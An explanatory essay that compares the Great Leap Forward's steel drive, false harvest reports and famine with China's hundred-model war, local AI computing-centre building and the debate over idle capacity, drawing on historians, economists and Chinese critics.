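# The Great Leap Forward as a warning about China's state-led AI drives

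## What happened in 1958, and what is campaign-style mobilization?

The Great Leap Forward (大跃进) was a campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1958 to raise China's industrial and farm output rapidly through mass mobilization. It ended in the deadliest famine in history. Since 2023, some Chinese commentators have cited it as a warning about China's AI drive. They mainly criticize the hundred-model war (百模大战), the rush of Chinese firms and institutes to release large models (大模型), which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Parts of the history behind this comparison are more complicated than the popular version.

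### The steel drive

On 1 January 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and with the United States in twenty to thirty (An, Li and Yang, 2001, *China's Great Leap*). Steel output was the main measure of progress. In August, with the year already two-thirds gone, the leadership set the 1958 target at 10.7 million tonnes, double the 5.35 million tonnes made in 1957. A photograph caption from that year, MoMA's *The Great Leap Forward, China, 1958*, gives the same quota and also describes it as a doubling.

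The drive began in June 1957, when engineers met to discuss small blast furnaces of modern design, sized for local needs in places with poor transport. Most of them approved. The historian of technology Donald Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, considers this a sensible plan for its time. In April 1958 the government announced 13,000 small steelworks. The official count reached 50,000 by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by the middle of September. That month Mao visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province, was greatly impressed, and on 29 September urged the peasants to build their own furnaces.

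Backyard furnaces (土高炉) were small and improvised, and untrained people used them to make iron and steel. The steel drive involved 90 million people, or roughly one Chinese in seven, according to Zhao Shengzhong's history of official statistics during the Leap, *躍進型「統計」體制的形成及其後果* (2000). In Yunfu, a county in Guangdong, officials put up more than 300 furnaces and assigned over 130,000 workers to them. The workers felled trees for fuel and produced heaps of half-fused iron and iron oxide, according to a caption on the website Everyday Life in Maoist China. People also fed household goods into the furnaces. Han Yuzhu, interviewed half a century later for SHINE's *From backyard smelter to modern industry*, brought the family's spare pots and pans, along with a copper lock smashed off a clothes chest.

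A small blast furnace is harder to run than it looks. Wagner explains that the operator had to judge the process by sound, smell and colour, and learned to do so in a long apprenticeship. The people with that experience lived in the poorest and most isolated regions, where villagers had never stopped making iron. Engineers who might have pointed out these difficulties had reason to keep quiet, since the party had demoted or dismissed many experts in its Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957.

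Premier Zhou Enlai reported in August 1959 that China had made 13.69 million tonnes of pig iron (the crude metal from a blast furnace, which a steelworks then refines) in 1958. Modern plants made 9.5 million tonnes of this and small furnaces about 4 million. Zhou left out of the total another 4 to 5 million tonnes that was good only for simple farm tools. On these figures, about half of what the small furnaces produced was unfit for steelmaking. SHINE reports that the country met its steel target on paper, but that only 8 million tonnes, about three-quarters, was usable. Xu Yongqi, a former head of the steelmaker Shougang, cites expert estimates of the loss at about 20 billion yuan.

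Wagner thinks that the backyard furnaces get far too much attention. The mass campaign lasted only a few months at the end of 1958, and most of the usable small-furnace iron came from scaled-down modern furnaces or from traditional ones run by experienced workers. Costs varied enormously even among the serious small works, from 108 to 852 yuan per tonne in a survey of 104 of them that year. Wagner's correction is useful because it separates the small producers who knew the work from the millions who did not. It is harder to accept Wagner's further claim that the backyard campaign had no major consequences. That may be true of the metal, but the campaign also needed workers, and Mao's appeal went out at harvest time. A former commune official in Henan province remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest." An and colleagues show that the farm labour force fell by 38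 million between 1957 and 1958 as people left for factories, irrigation works and furnaces, and some grain rotted in the fields.

### From false harvest reports to empty granaries

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and the following summer "launching a satellite" (放卫星) became slang for announcing a spectacular and usually false production record. In Sui county, Hubei, one township dug up the rice from 9.75 mu of land (about two-thirds of a hectare), replanted it in a single plot and announced a yield of 30 tonnes per mu. In Shouzhang, Shandong, officials multiplied the number of plants by the yield of one plant. Pingjiang county in Hunan, Zhao writes, swapped its high figure for 1957 with its low one for 1958. In *全民大煉鋼鐵*, a memoir by a local official in Jiangxi, Cai Mingliang (2010) recalls hearing of such yields from Poyang, another county in the province, when Cai's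 own villages were hoping for half a tonne per mu with good seed and a lot of manure. Cai and colleagues could hardly believe the news.

Communes competed to promise the biggest harvests, and their leaders did not really have to believe the promises. If the neighbours promised to double their harvest, a commune's leaders promised to triple theirs, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Provinces competed too. In March 1958 Wu Zhipu, who represented Henan at a party conference in Chengdu, promised Mao that the province would reach in one year goals meant to take far longer. *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動*, a study of Wu's part in the Leap, quotes Mao as replying that Henan should try it for a year and that, if it worked, every other province could launch a leap of its own.

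Officials who reported honestly risked punishment. In August 1958 the heads of five or six provincial statistics offices complained to Xue Muqiao, the national director, that their party committees had ordered them to submit false accounts and threatened to punish them if they refused. In Zhenyuan county, Gansu, the county head and a deputy reported truthfully that people were short of grain. Their superiors declared them the leaders of a counter-revolutionary clique. The police arrested 1,503 people in the case, and 333 of them died in prison, according to Zhao.

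Added together, the reports greatly overstated the national harvest. China grew 195 million tonnes of grain in 1957. The forecast for 1958 reached 525 million, and the first official result was 375 million. The government cut this to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million twenty years later, and An and colleagues suspect that even the last figure is partly a guess. At the time, leaders worried about where to store the supposed surplus. Communes cut the area sown with grain by more than 13 percent between 1957 and 1959, and the state raised its grain exports.

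Inflated harvest reports did their worst damage through procurement, the share of each harvest that the state took to feed the cities, export and hold in reserve. In a hypothetical example, a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, but its leaders report 300. The state takes 30 percent of the reported harvest, or 90 tonnes, which leaves the village 10 tonnes to live on. If the leaders had reported the true harvest, the state would have taken 30 tonnes at the same rate and left 70.

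In Guangshan county, Henan, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the true figure was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was 32 percent of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the actual one. When the peasants could deliver only 62,500 tonnes, the officials accused them of hiding the rest and launched a brutal campaign to find it. Across the country, procurement rose from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, although the harvest had shrunk. Grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 193 in 1959 and 182 in 1960.

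The leadership might have turned back in the summer of 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a deferential private letter about exaggeration and waste during a party meeting at Lushan. Mao took it as an attack, removed Peng, and intensified the Leap for a time. The national statistics bureau, which had just submitted a hundred reports on real problems, apologized for them and wrote a dozen or so new ones to prove that the policy was right.

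Estimates of the death toll differ widely because demographers have to infer it from later censuses and incomplete records. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite a range of 16.5 to 45 million. The Association for Asian Studies gives 23 to 55 million, with 30 million the most common figure.

### What economists have found about the causes

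Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), attribute 61 percent of the fall in grain output to two policies: the government moved resources out of farming and took too much grain from the peasants. Taking too much grain one year reduced the next year's crop, because people who had eaten too little over the winter were too weak to plant and harvest properly. An earlier version of the study, with Mark Yuying An, used records from 25 provinces for 1954 to 1977 to estimate how grain output depended on labour, land, machinery, weather, communal dining and the food left to farm workers. It attributed about 80 percent of the fall to the two policies and 16 percent to bad weather, which was the official explanation. The gap between 80 and 61 percent shows how much these estimates depend on the details of the model, but in both versions policy accounts for most of the collapse.

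Meng and colleagues estimate that, even after procurement, the countryside as a whole still held almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. People starved because the grain was in the wrong places, and death rates were highest in the provinces that grew the most food per head. The harvest statistics of those years are unreliable, so the researchers reconstructed production from weather, soil and other data that nobody had reason to falsify. They also checked the pattern against the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census.

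Their explanation is a rigid procurement plan. The government set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, demanded a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas when the crop failed. Productive regions had the largest shortfalls against the plan, so they lost the most food. Meng and colleagues calculate that this accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Over-procurement could have happened without any false reports, because a fixed target and slow reporting from local officials would have been enough. False reports made the rigid system much more dangerous, but the familiar story that local exaggeration explains everything is the one the central government told when it blamed local leaders.

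Kung and Chen offered a third account in 2011, in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*. They compared provinces under full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces under alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion, and found that the alternates took about 3 percent more grain. This would be the best statistical evidence that career ambition drove the disaster, but it is now in serious doubt. The American Political Science Review, which published the paper, has issued an expression of concern (*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, 2023), warning of errors "that make the core findings unreliable" and saying that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had tested the idea again by comparing officials just above and just below the line between the two ranks, and again reported a gap in procurement. For now, episodes like those in Henan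 are safer evidence of rivalry among officials than any regression.

### Campaign-style mobilization and the whole-nation system

Campaign-style mobilization (运动式) is government by bursts of political pressure that override normal procedure to meet a target set from above. The sociologist Zhou Xueguang describes it as temporarily replacing bureaucratic routine with political mobilization. He treats it as a recurring feature of the Chinese state, not a relic of Mao's time. Rulers in Beijing want uniform control over a very large country, but they also want local governments that can solve local problems, which requires discretion. Local officials drift from central policy, and because ordinary supervision is too slow to bring them back, the centre uses campaigns to reassert control. Campaigns also appeal to local officials because they make clear which of many competing duties matters that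 year.

A campaign pushes aside the people whose routine work is to notice mistakes, as happened at the statistics bureau. In February 1958 Xue Muqiao still insisted that not every new movement needed its own set of forms and surveys. By June a national meeting had adopted the rule that statisticians would supply whatever figures party leaders needed and follow the political movement wherever it went. Steel reports went from monthly to every ten days, then weekly, then daily. When the steel disappointed, Xue told provincial directors that the main gain was in tempering the people and teaching peasants about industry, not in the tonnage, which made it hard to judge the drive a failure.

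Supporters of state-led technology drives prefer to cite China's nuclear bomb and satellite programme as an example of the whole-nation system (举国体制), in which the state concentrates money, people and institutions on one strategic goal. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. The programme drew on the same power to override ordinary priorities as the steel drive did, and it continued through the famine years. But it was a concentrated project under specialists, with a few defined goals, while the steel drive was a mass campaign. Party committees also could not explain away a failure, because a test would show whether a bomb worked.

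A later drive can resemble 1958 in some respects and not in others, so it helps to check the features one at a time:

- A target from above that reflects ambition more than capacity. In 1959 Zhou Enlai even graded the ambition: industrial growth of 20 percent a year was a leap, 25 percent a great leap and 30 percent an especially great one.
- Mass entry by the unqualified. Large numbers alone are not enough, given that some of the small ironworks of 1958 were competent.
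- Rivalry among officials, whose standing depends on matching or beating what their neighbours announce.
- False reports that superiors accept and act on. In 1960 some twenty neighbourhood workshops in Nanjing overstated their output almost eightfold, which was absurd but starved nobody. The grain figures killed people because the state collected grain by them.
- No one free to correct the reports, whether an engineer, a statistician, a county head or a defence minister.

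## Who compares China's AI drives with the Great Leap Forward, and what do they claim?

*China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era*, an English-language essay published in spring 2025 in The Daily Economy, an American free-market institute's outlet, makes the comparison at length. The author's grandfather led a production team in rural northern China during the Leap and remembered everyone talking about "launching satellites". A "satellite" was a claim that made national headlines, such as a farmer saying he had raised a pig the size of a Volvo. The author writes that everybody believed these stories, including Mao, who sent free grain to Romania and Albania while millions of Chinese starved.

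DeepSeek brought the memory back early in 2025, when people were discussing the Chinese company's chatbot as a competitor to ChatGPT. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. French colleagues and American friends kept asking the author about Chinese AI products with strange names.

Most of the argument that follows is about rivalry with the United States and has little to do with satellites. The author thinks that China is building AI because the United States is, not because Chinese customers want it, and that the same rivalry led to China's nuclear weapons and its surplus of solar panels and 5G equipment. The author describes a pattern in which a copied breakthrough attracts mass investment, a half-finished product stirs national pride, and the result is fraud, waste and a burst bubble. The nuclear example fits this pattern badly, because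 China was also following other countries there and its bombs worked.

The author also argues that Chinese developers have the talent but work under censorship, in a political culture that distrusts entrepreneurs and does not forgive failure. Censorship is also said to leave Chinese chatbots short of training text, because the Great Firewall blocks much of the foreign internet. This is doubtful. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a survey of critics inside China, describes a worry that developers who look for training data beyond the Firewall expose their models to content the party does not control.

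The author claims that China "develops AI as if it were going through another Great Leap Forward", citing white papers that trace a Chinese AI roadmap back to 1979 and count more than 4,311 leading AI enterprises at the end of 2024. "I bet most of these companies are not developing AI," the author writes, comparing them to the shoemakers who went into solar panels in the early 2000s once subsidies arrived. The author gives no breakdown of what the companies do. If that guess is right, the parallel is with the untrained steelmakers of 1958 more than with the false harvest reports. To justify the satellites in its title, the essay would need an example of a fabricated Chinese AI result, and the author names none, from DeepSeek or anyone else.

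The economic part of the case concerns jobs. China expected 12.22 million new university graduates in 2025, up from 11.79 million in 2024, and it still employs people to press lift buttons. The author concludes that AI will hurt such an economy, and suggests that the most effective use of AI in China so far is writing civil servants' party study notes. That harm would be nearly the opposite of what went wrong in 1958, when the steel drive took workers whom the farms could not spare.

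The Daily Economy describes three possible outcomes. The state might keep AI mainly for military use and economic planning, and give consumers a censored version. It might ban AI from labour-intensive industries to protect jobs. Or it might run AI as a prestige project, with little real use in schools, offices or factories, until the leadership turns to another project, perhaps Mars. In all three cases, the author expects China's institutions to prevent it from ever leading in AI. None of the outcomes involves anything like the Great Leap Forward's famine, and the author says that having too many solar panels is not a matter of life or death.

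A ban in factories looks less likely now than it did that spring. In August 2025 the government set out AI Plus (人工智能+), a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, calls it a central policy of the party-state and says it relies on cheerleading that leads Chinese outlets to publish unrealistic reports. Such reports are a better reason than the number of companies to compare the AI drive with the "satellites" of the Great Leap Forward, as inflated production claims were called.

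The essay criticizes the whole AI drive and does not mention the hundred-model war. It is one person's view, written in English for foreign readers, so it cannot show how common the comparison is among Chinese commentators.

### Criticism in China that leaves 1958 out

Critics inside China have made many of the same complaints in much milder words. None of the critics Fu quotes mentions the Great Leap Forward. They use stock phrases of Chinese economic policy, above all "rushing in together" (一哄而上), which means everyone entering the same industry at once, and "duplicate construction" (重复建设), which means many localities building the same kind of project. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used both in 2025. Tan warned against rushing into AI together and then rushing out together, and said that not every province and city needed to build the same things. The result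 could be overcapacity and a tangle of bad debts.

Much of this criticism concerns local governments. Pan Helin, an economist who sits on an expert committee under the industry ministry, warned that they were blindly backing new industries with tax breaks or direct investment. Wang Yong of Peking University said that some of them regard any further work on traditional industry as backward. The party secretary of Guangxi, which plays a small part in Chinese AI, said the region "cannot be absent" from the field. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a conference whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

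The Great Leap comparison is a more serious charge than a complaint about rushing in together, although the rush does sound like 1958, when each province was anxious not to fall behind its neighbours. A critic who complains of the rush accepts the goal and asks for better coordination, often from Beijing. In 1958, Beijing was the source of the pressure and punished officials who reported that the policy was failing. Xi could hardly have meant to accuse Beijing of that. Fu's own parallels are with solar panels, electric vehicles and semiconductors, more recent cases in which local governments also put money into redundant projects.

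Some of the scientists Fu quotes object to hype more than to waste. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people generalize isolated successes without regard to context and then promise too much. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, finds the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". These complaints are closer to the one about "satellites", the invented rice yields of 1958, though Mei is describing real successes that people have oversold. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, criticized the hundred-model war as a waste of computing power, again without mentioning 1958.

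An Xiaopeng, a technology policy expert interviewed by China Electronics News (2024), used a different comparison, warning of a "Galápagos" danger in the Chinese market for large models. The word usually refers to products that evolve in isolation and cannot compete elsewhere, as Japanese mobile phones once did. An wanted a clear line between general models and those built for one industry, and a single large market for them. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the economists Guo and Xu (2026) forecast that China cannot lead, which is nearly the same forecast as the Daily Economy essay's. They base it on weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which economists can measure.

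People in China may think of 1958 without saying so, because public criticism there is often indirect. The Daily Economy mentions more than 3,000 ways of referring to one political figure without using the name. It also tells of a civil servant who published an article about AI doing three months of office work in three days, then saw the irony and withdrew it. Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, writes that the Cultural Revolution, Mao's later campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, "is barely mentioned in modern China". The Great Leap may be somewhat easier to discuss, at least as history, since the Shanghai outlet SHINE interviewed Han Yuzhu about the family's pots and pans. Using the Leap to criticize a policy that the current leader supports is presumably riskier.

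Even vocabulary from the Great Leap Forward can be used without criticism. In August 2025 a commentary in the *People's Daily* urged localities to develop AI by "local methods" (土办法). The first character means local or homespun and also begins the Chinese word for a backyard furnace. The commentary recommended these methods and argued against everyone doing the same thing.

### The history in the word "hundred"

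The 'hundred-model war' also has a name with a history, but that history involves episodes other than the Great Leap Forward. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, traces one of the first recorded uses to a podcast of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. An unnamed Chinese entrepreneur said that everyone agreed China must have its own large model, and expected competition to leave a few strong ones. The Daily Economy essay opens with the elimination of thousands of Chinese AI companies as a sign of trouble. The entrepreneur, however, saw many failures as part of the process, whereas Mao did not plan for most of the furnaces to fail.

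State media took up the phrase. In July 2023, when Chinese companies, universities and institutes had released a few dozen models, the Shanghai paper *Xinmin Evening News* announced that the war was about to break out. By the end of the year, state television had listed the phrase among its top ten buzzwords.

In Chinese, the phrase differs by one character from the name of the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战), a 1940 Communist attack on the Japanese army that the party later celebrated for courage and sacrifice. Colville notes that the similarity makes releasing another chatbot sound heroic. Mao removed the offensive's commander, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticizing the Leap, but nothing suggests that anyone chose the phrase with that in mind.

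Colville also jokes about letting "a hundred models bloom". This refers to the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956, when Mao invited intellectuals to criticize the party. Many who accepted became targets of the Anti-Rightist Campaign a year later, which connects the Hundred Flowers to the Great Leap. Colville's point, however, is that the models lacked variety. Many resembled ChatGPT, down to the layout of the web page. Another unnamed entrepreneur quoted there says a company would release one anyway because doing nothing would make it look "not very active". Commune leaders in 1958 faced similar pressure, but neither Colville nor the entrepreneur mentions the Leap.

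Some comparisons with Mao also favour Chinese AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, likens the country's approach to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao's civil war strategy of building strength among the peasants before taking the towns. In Di's analogy, the countryside is the developers abroad and the poorer countries that adopt China's free, open models. Di contrasts this practical approach with an American quest for machines that surpass human beings.

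### The Great Leap as a warning to companies

Other writers have used the Great Leap Forward to warn people who have nothing to do with the Chinese government. Christian Auty's article on AI in Fortune (August 2023) opens with a dinner in Moscow in 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet farming would overtake America's in fifteen years, and Mao could not resist answering that China might overtake British steel production in the same time, a boast that became policy. Auty then writes that "we" now face another great opportunity, so the warning is for the magazine's readers.

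Hanchung Lee carries the idea much further in "The AI Great Leap Forward", a satire of companies that order all their staff to use AI, posted on 5 April 2026 on a machine-learning blog (Lee, in *Han, Not Solo*). Lee is a senior director of data and AI at the credit-rating firm Moody's and has a forthcoming book on how to evaluate language models, according to the publisher's page (Manning, *Hanchung Lee*). Evaluation is also the essay's serious subject.

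Lee compares the backyard furnaces to the tools that marketing, sales and product teams now build for themselves. These tools look finished but produce wrong outputs, and nobody notices because nobody on the team knows what a correct output would look like. Lee compares the harvest reports to the teams' productivity claims. One team says that AI has cut its development time by 40 percent, another says 60, and a third says it has automated 80 percent of its analysts' work, although it employs as many people as before. The board is delighted and invests more. Lee's version is unusually faithful to the history because someone higher up acts on the false figures.

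Lee also discusses the Leap's campaign against sparrows, which writers on China's AI tend to ignore. Mao's government had sparrows killed because they ate grain, but they also ate locusts, which then destroyed far more. Lee compares the sparrows to middle managers, software testers and others whose knowledge a company discovers only after it has dismissed them. Lee compares the Hundred Flowers campaign to companies asking employees to write down their expertise as instructions for AI agents. Employees suspect they are training their own replacements, so they leave out the difficult cases or make the instructions depend on files that only they maintain.

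The figures from Lee's meetings are illustrations, and the essay has only one named case with an outcome. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that it would replace Salesforce and other bought software with tools it had built using AI. It ended up replacing Salesforce with another supplier's product. Lee likens this to the failed furnaces of the Great Leap Forward, but the case also shows a limit of the comparison, because Klarna could buy other software when its own was no good, while a commune that had lost its harvest had no other source of food.

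Lee's account and the Daily Economy article differ on what people believed in 1958. Lee writes that everyone knew the numbers were fake but reported them anyway, for fear of being called saboteurs. In the grandfather's story in the Daily Economy, everyone believed them, including Mao. Belief seems to have depended on a person's position. Provincial statisticians knew that their accounts were false, while leaders in Beijing were planning for a surplus.

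## Did the hundred-model war and the local AI drives repeat the overreach of 1958?

The phrase "hundred-model war" began as slang among developers in March 2023, and state media began using it that summer. Colville writes that ChatGPT's popularity with Chinese users pushed companies to release their own models, since whoever made one that became widely used in China would make a fortune.

Robin Li of Baidu cited an outside report that counted 79 large models in June 2023 and 238 in October, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources*. By mid-2024 there were more than 300. Government statisticians reported in March 2024 that only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT, so on these figures roughly two in three were not.

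Li made the best-known case against the rush at an industry forum in Shenzhen in November 2023. He compared large models to operating systems, saying that developers need only a few on which to build many applications. But companies and "even cities", he said, were stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. Li stood to gain from having fewer rivals, and Baidu had released its own latest model only a month earlier (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Speaking in Shanghai in July 2024 to an audience that included officials, he said that large models had helped China catch up, but that there were now too many of them with too few practical uses.

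He had a point about computing power, because in October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Stockpiles eased the shortage at first, but chips being used to train a ChatGPT lookalike were unavailable for other work. Many of the models were lookalikes, and by late 2023 analysts were complaining that they were too similar. Companies had little else to compete on, so they cut their prices. In July 2024 *People's Daily* Online renamed the contest the "Hundred Model Price War" and presented it as a healthy test of companies' abilities.

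Many of the start-ups did not last. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, a July 2026 issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarizes an article on why star researchers were returning to big technology companies. One reason was the collapse of the 2023 boom in large-model start-ups. But two start-ups from that boom, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. New competitors also kept arriving, including the phone maker Xiaomi, which released its first models in 2025. Within a year, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

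### How far did the state direct the rush?

In 2017, years before the hundred-model war, the state published a national plan to match the world's best in AI by 2020 and to lead by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities then built research parks and offered subsidies, competing to become national AI hubs. Government venture funds, which had existed since 2005, began investing in AI and put money into inland regions that had no private investors.

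Colville calls the hundred-model war "carefully coordinated and encouraged by the state", but only the encouragement is easy to document. The government first responded to the chatbots by trying to restrain them. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July adopted many of their suggestions. Even then, the regulator registered only 64 generative AI services in 2023, far fewer than the number of models. In 1958, by contrast, the government invited everyone to take part, and the experts who might have objected kept quiet.

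Political pressure played a part. Colville thinks that many companies launched models merely to appear to meet political demands, much as communes in 1958 had to match their neighbours' promises. But a company that launched no model risked its reputation and perhaps some official favour, whereas an honest county head in 1958 risked prison.

Private investors were also free to leave, and many did. In the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier. State-owned companies and local governments took the lead instead, rushing to install DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts. Singer and Sheehan attribute this partly to officials' wish to attract investment and look competent. The drive therefore became more political after the model war than during it.

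DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Heavy state attention came after its success. Provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government support played a substantial role in the rise of China's open models, which anyone can download and modify, but was not the only cause.

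Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, doubted that the state could run AI as it once ran the bomb programme. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, an audience member asked whether China could pool its computing resources for a major breakthrough. Xue replied that this might have been possible a few decades earlier, under the whole-nation system and a planned economy, but "today it would be very difficult." *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a pseudonymous account of the panel, calls this a sober answer, given that a government agency was already working on a national computing network. By mid-2026 that network connected about 70 percent of the country's AI computing resources. It is meant to give users anywhere access to computing power, much as a power grid supplies electricity, which is a more modest aim than devoting all of it to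 one project.

### Local governments and their computing centres

The resemblance to 1958 is stronger among local governments, where officials compete with one another. That competition explains Guangxi's "cannot be absent" and the complaints by Tan Tieniu and Pan Helin about duplication and blind subsidies. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count of the industries that cities named in their plans for 2026 to 2030. AI appears in the plans of 119 of the 293 cities at that level of government, which ranks it only fourteenth. The "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft ranks first, with 257 cities, so cities clearly copy their neighbours in other industries too.

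Singer and Sheehan, writing shortly before the government published its detailed programme, described AI Plus as "more like a policy meme", a rallying cry that local governments turn into their own targets. Liaoning province, for example, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In the 1958 steel drive, by contrast, the leadership itself set the impossible target.

The most visible result is the computing centre, a building full of AI chips whose owner rents out time on them. Local authorities and companies put 458 such projects out to tender in 2024. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Huxiu explains that local governments judge success by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power, while the companies that might use a centre care about how many hours its chips work and what the results cost. An official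 can therefore meet every target with a centre that has few customers.

Subsidies made this worse. Local governments gave construction grants and issued computing vouchers, which pay part of a customer's bill for computing time. *警惕算力泡沫* ("Beware the computing bubble", 2026), another article on Huxiu, says the subsidies attracted investors who did not understand the industry. These investors are probably the best modern counterpart to the untrained steelmakers. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 towns and counties were winning data centre investments ahead of some major cities.

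China had more than 500 AI computing centres operating by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, calculated that the country's AI chips could have supplied 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one chip working for one hour). Customers used 1.4 billion, or 37 percent. A research institute at the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30 percent, and Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, said it was below 30 percent.

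These figures do not quite show that 70 percent of the investment is standing idle, though the Huxiu article on the bubble treats them as independent confirmation of it. Zhang gets 0.3 by multiplying how fast the chips run compared with their specifications (0.6 on average) by how fully loaded they are (0.5). On these numbers, the chips carry half a full load, and the rest of the loss comes from their running slowly. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), which argues that talk of a general surplus is mistaken, lists five different meanings of "utilization" in the industry. It also objects to a figure that a JPMorgan report made famous, that up to 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle, because the figure lumps ordinary data centres together with those built for AI.

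Some data centres have clearly done badly. At one centre in western China with about a thousand chips, less than half of the rack space held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent of capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. The listed data centre company Sinnet (光环新网) added a record 26,000 cabinets in 2025, but filled only about 60 percent of its total and lost 759 million yuan.

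Demand for computing power is booming alongside the waste. The chief executive of Alibaba says hardly any chips in its cloud servers are idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and calls the assumption that they are empty "lazy". Chinese companies also rent computing power in South-East Asia because they cannot get enough at home.

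The shortage and the surplus coexist because computing power is not all alike. Local governments planned many centres in 2023 and 2024 for training large models, but most businesses turned out to want to run or adapt existing models, which often requires computers close to the user. Chinese chips also have software that is harder to use than Nvidia's. At a conference in November 2026, the telecoms executive Zheng Zheng said that customers are in places short of power rather than where power is cheap (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

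An underused computing centre could still attract customers, unlike the half-fused iron of the Great Leap Forward. But it has to attract them quickly, because a new generation of chips now arrives about every twelve months, and many centres will be out of date before they have paid for themselves.

The fashion for smaller purchases ended even sooner, within four months. In early 2025 hospitals and local governments bought "all-in-one machines", computers sold with a DeepSeek model already installed. According to reporting translated in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, many buyers wanted easy publicity and lacked the skills to maintain the machines.

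### Warnings from Beijing

In August 2025, a month after Xi Jinping asked whether every province should be developing AI, the government published its AI Plus programme. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the programme must avoid disorderly competition and rushing in together. A commentary in the *Economic Daily* (2025), *别再搞一哄而上的“人工智能+”*, told localities to stop rushing in and blamed some of them for chasing investment totals and numbers of projects. The planning agency has since tightened the rules for new large computing centres.

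In 1958 the leadership was urging the provinces on, and a year later the statistics bureau apologized for its accurate reports. In 2026 the embarrassing figure of 37 percent came from a ministry's own think tank. Officials are also freer to be unenthusiastic. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, as saying that large models are overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. Beijing therefore has a much better chance of learning that something is wrong than it had in 1958.

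Acting on the warnings is harder. 119 cities named AI in plans for a period that began after Xi's question, and nearly 400 more centres were still on the way a year after he asked it. Local officials seem to have heard both that they should not all pursue AI and that AI is the future, and the second message comes with investment targets. The warnings do not extend to the national goal, so they are little evidence of whether Beijing would tolerate an attack on the policy itself, which is how Mao took Peng Dehuai's letter in 1959.

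### Where the surviving models stand

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were close behind the best American ones. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who put the gap at around 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The two groups must be measuring different things, because their spring figures are too far apart to describe the same gap.

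The gap is larger when measured in time. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Scores can be close despite a lag of months because leading models all do well on the easier tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

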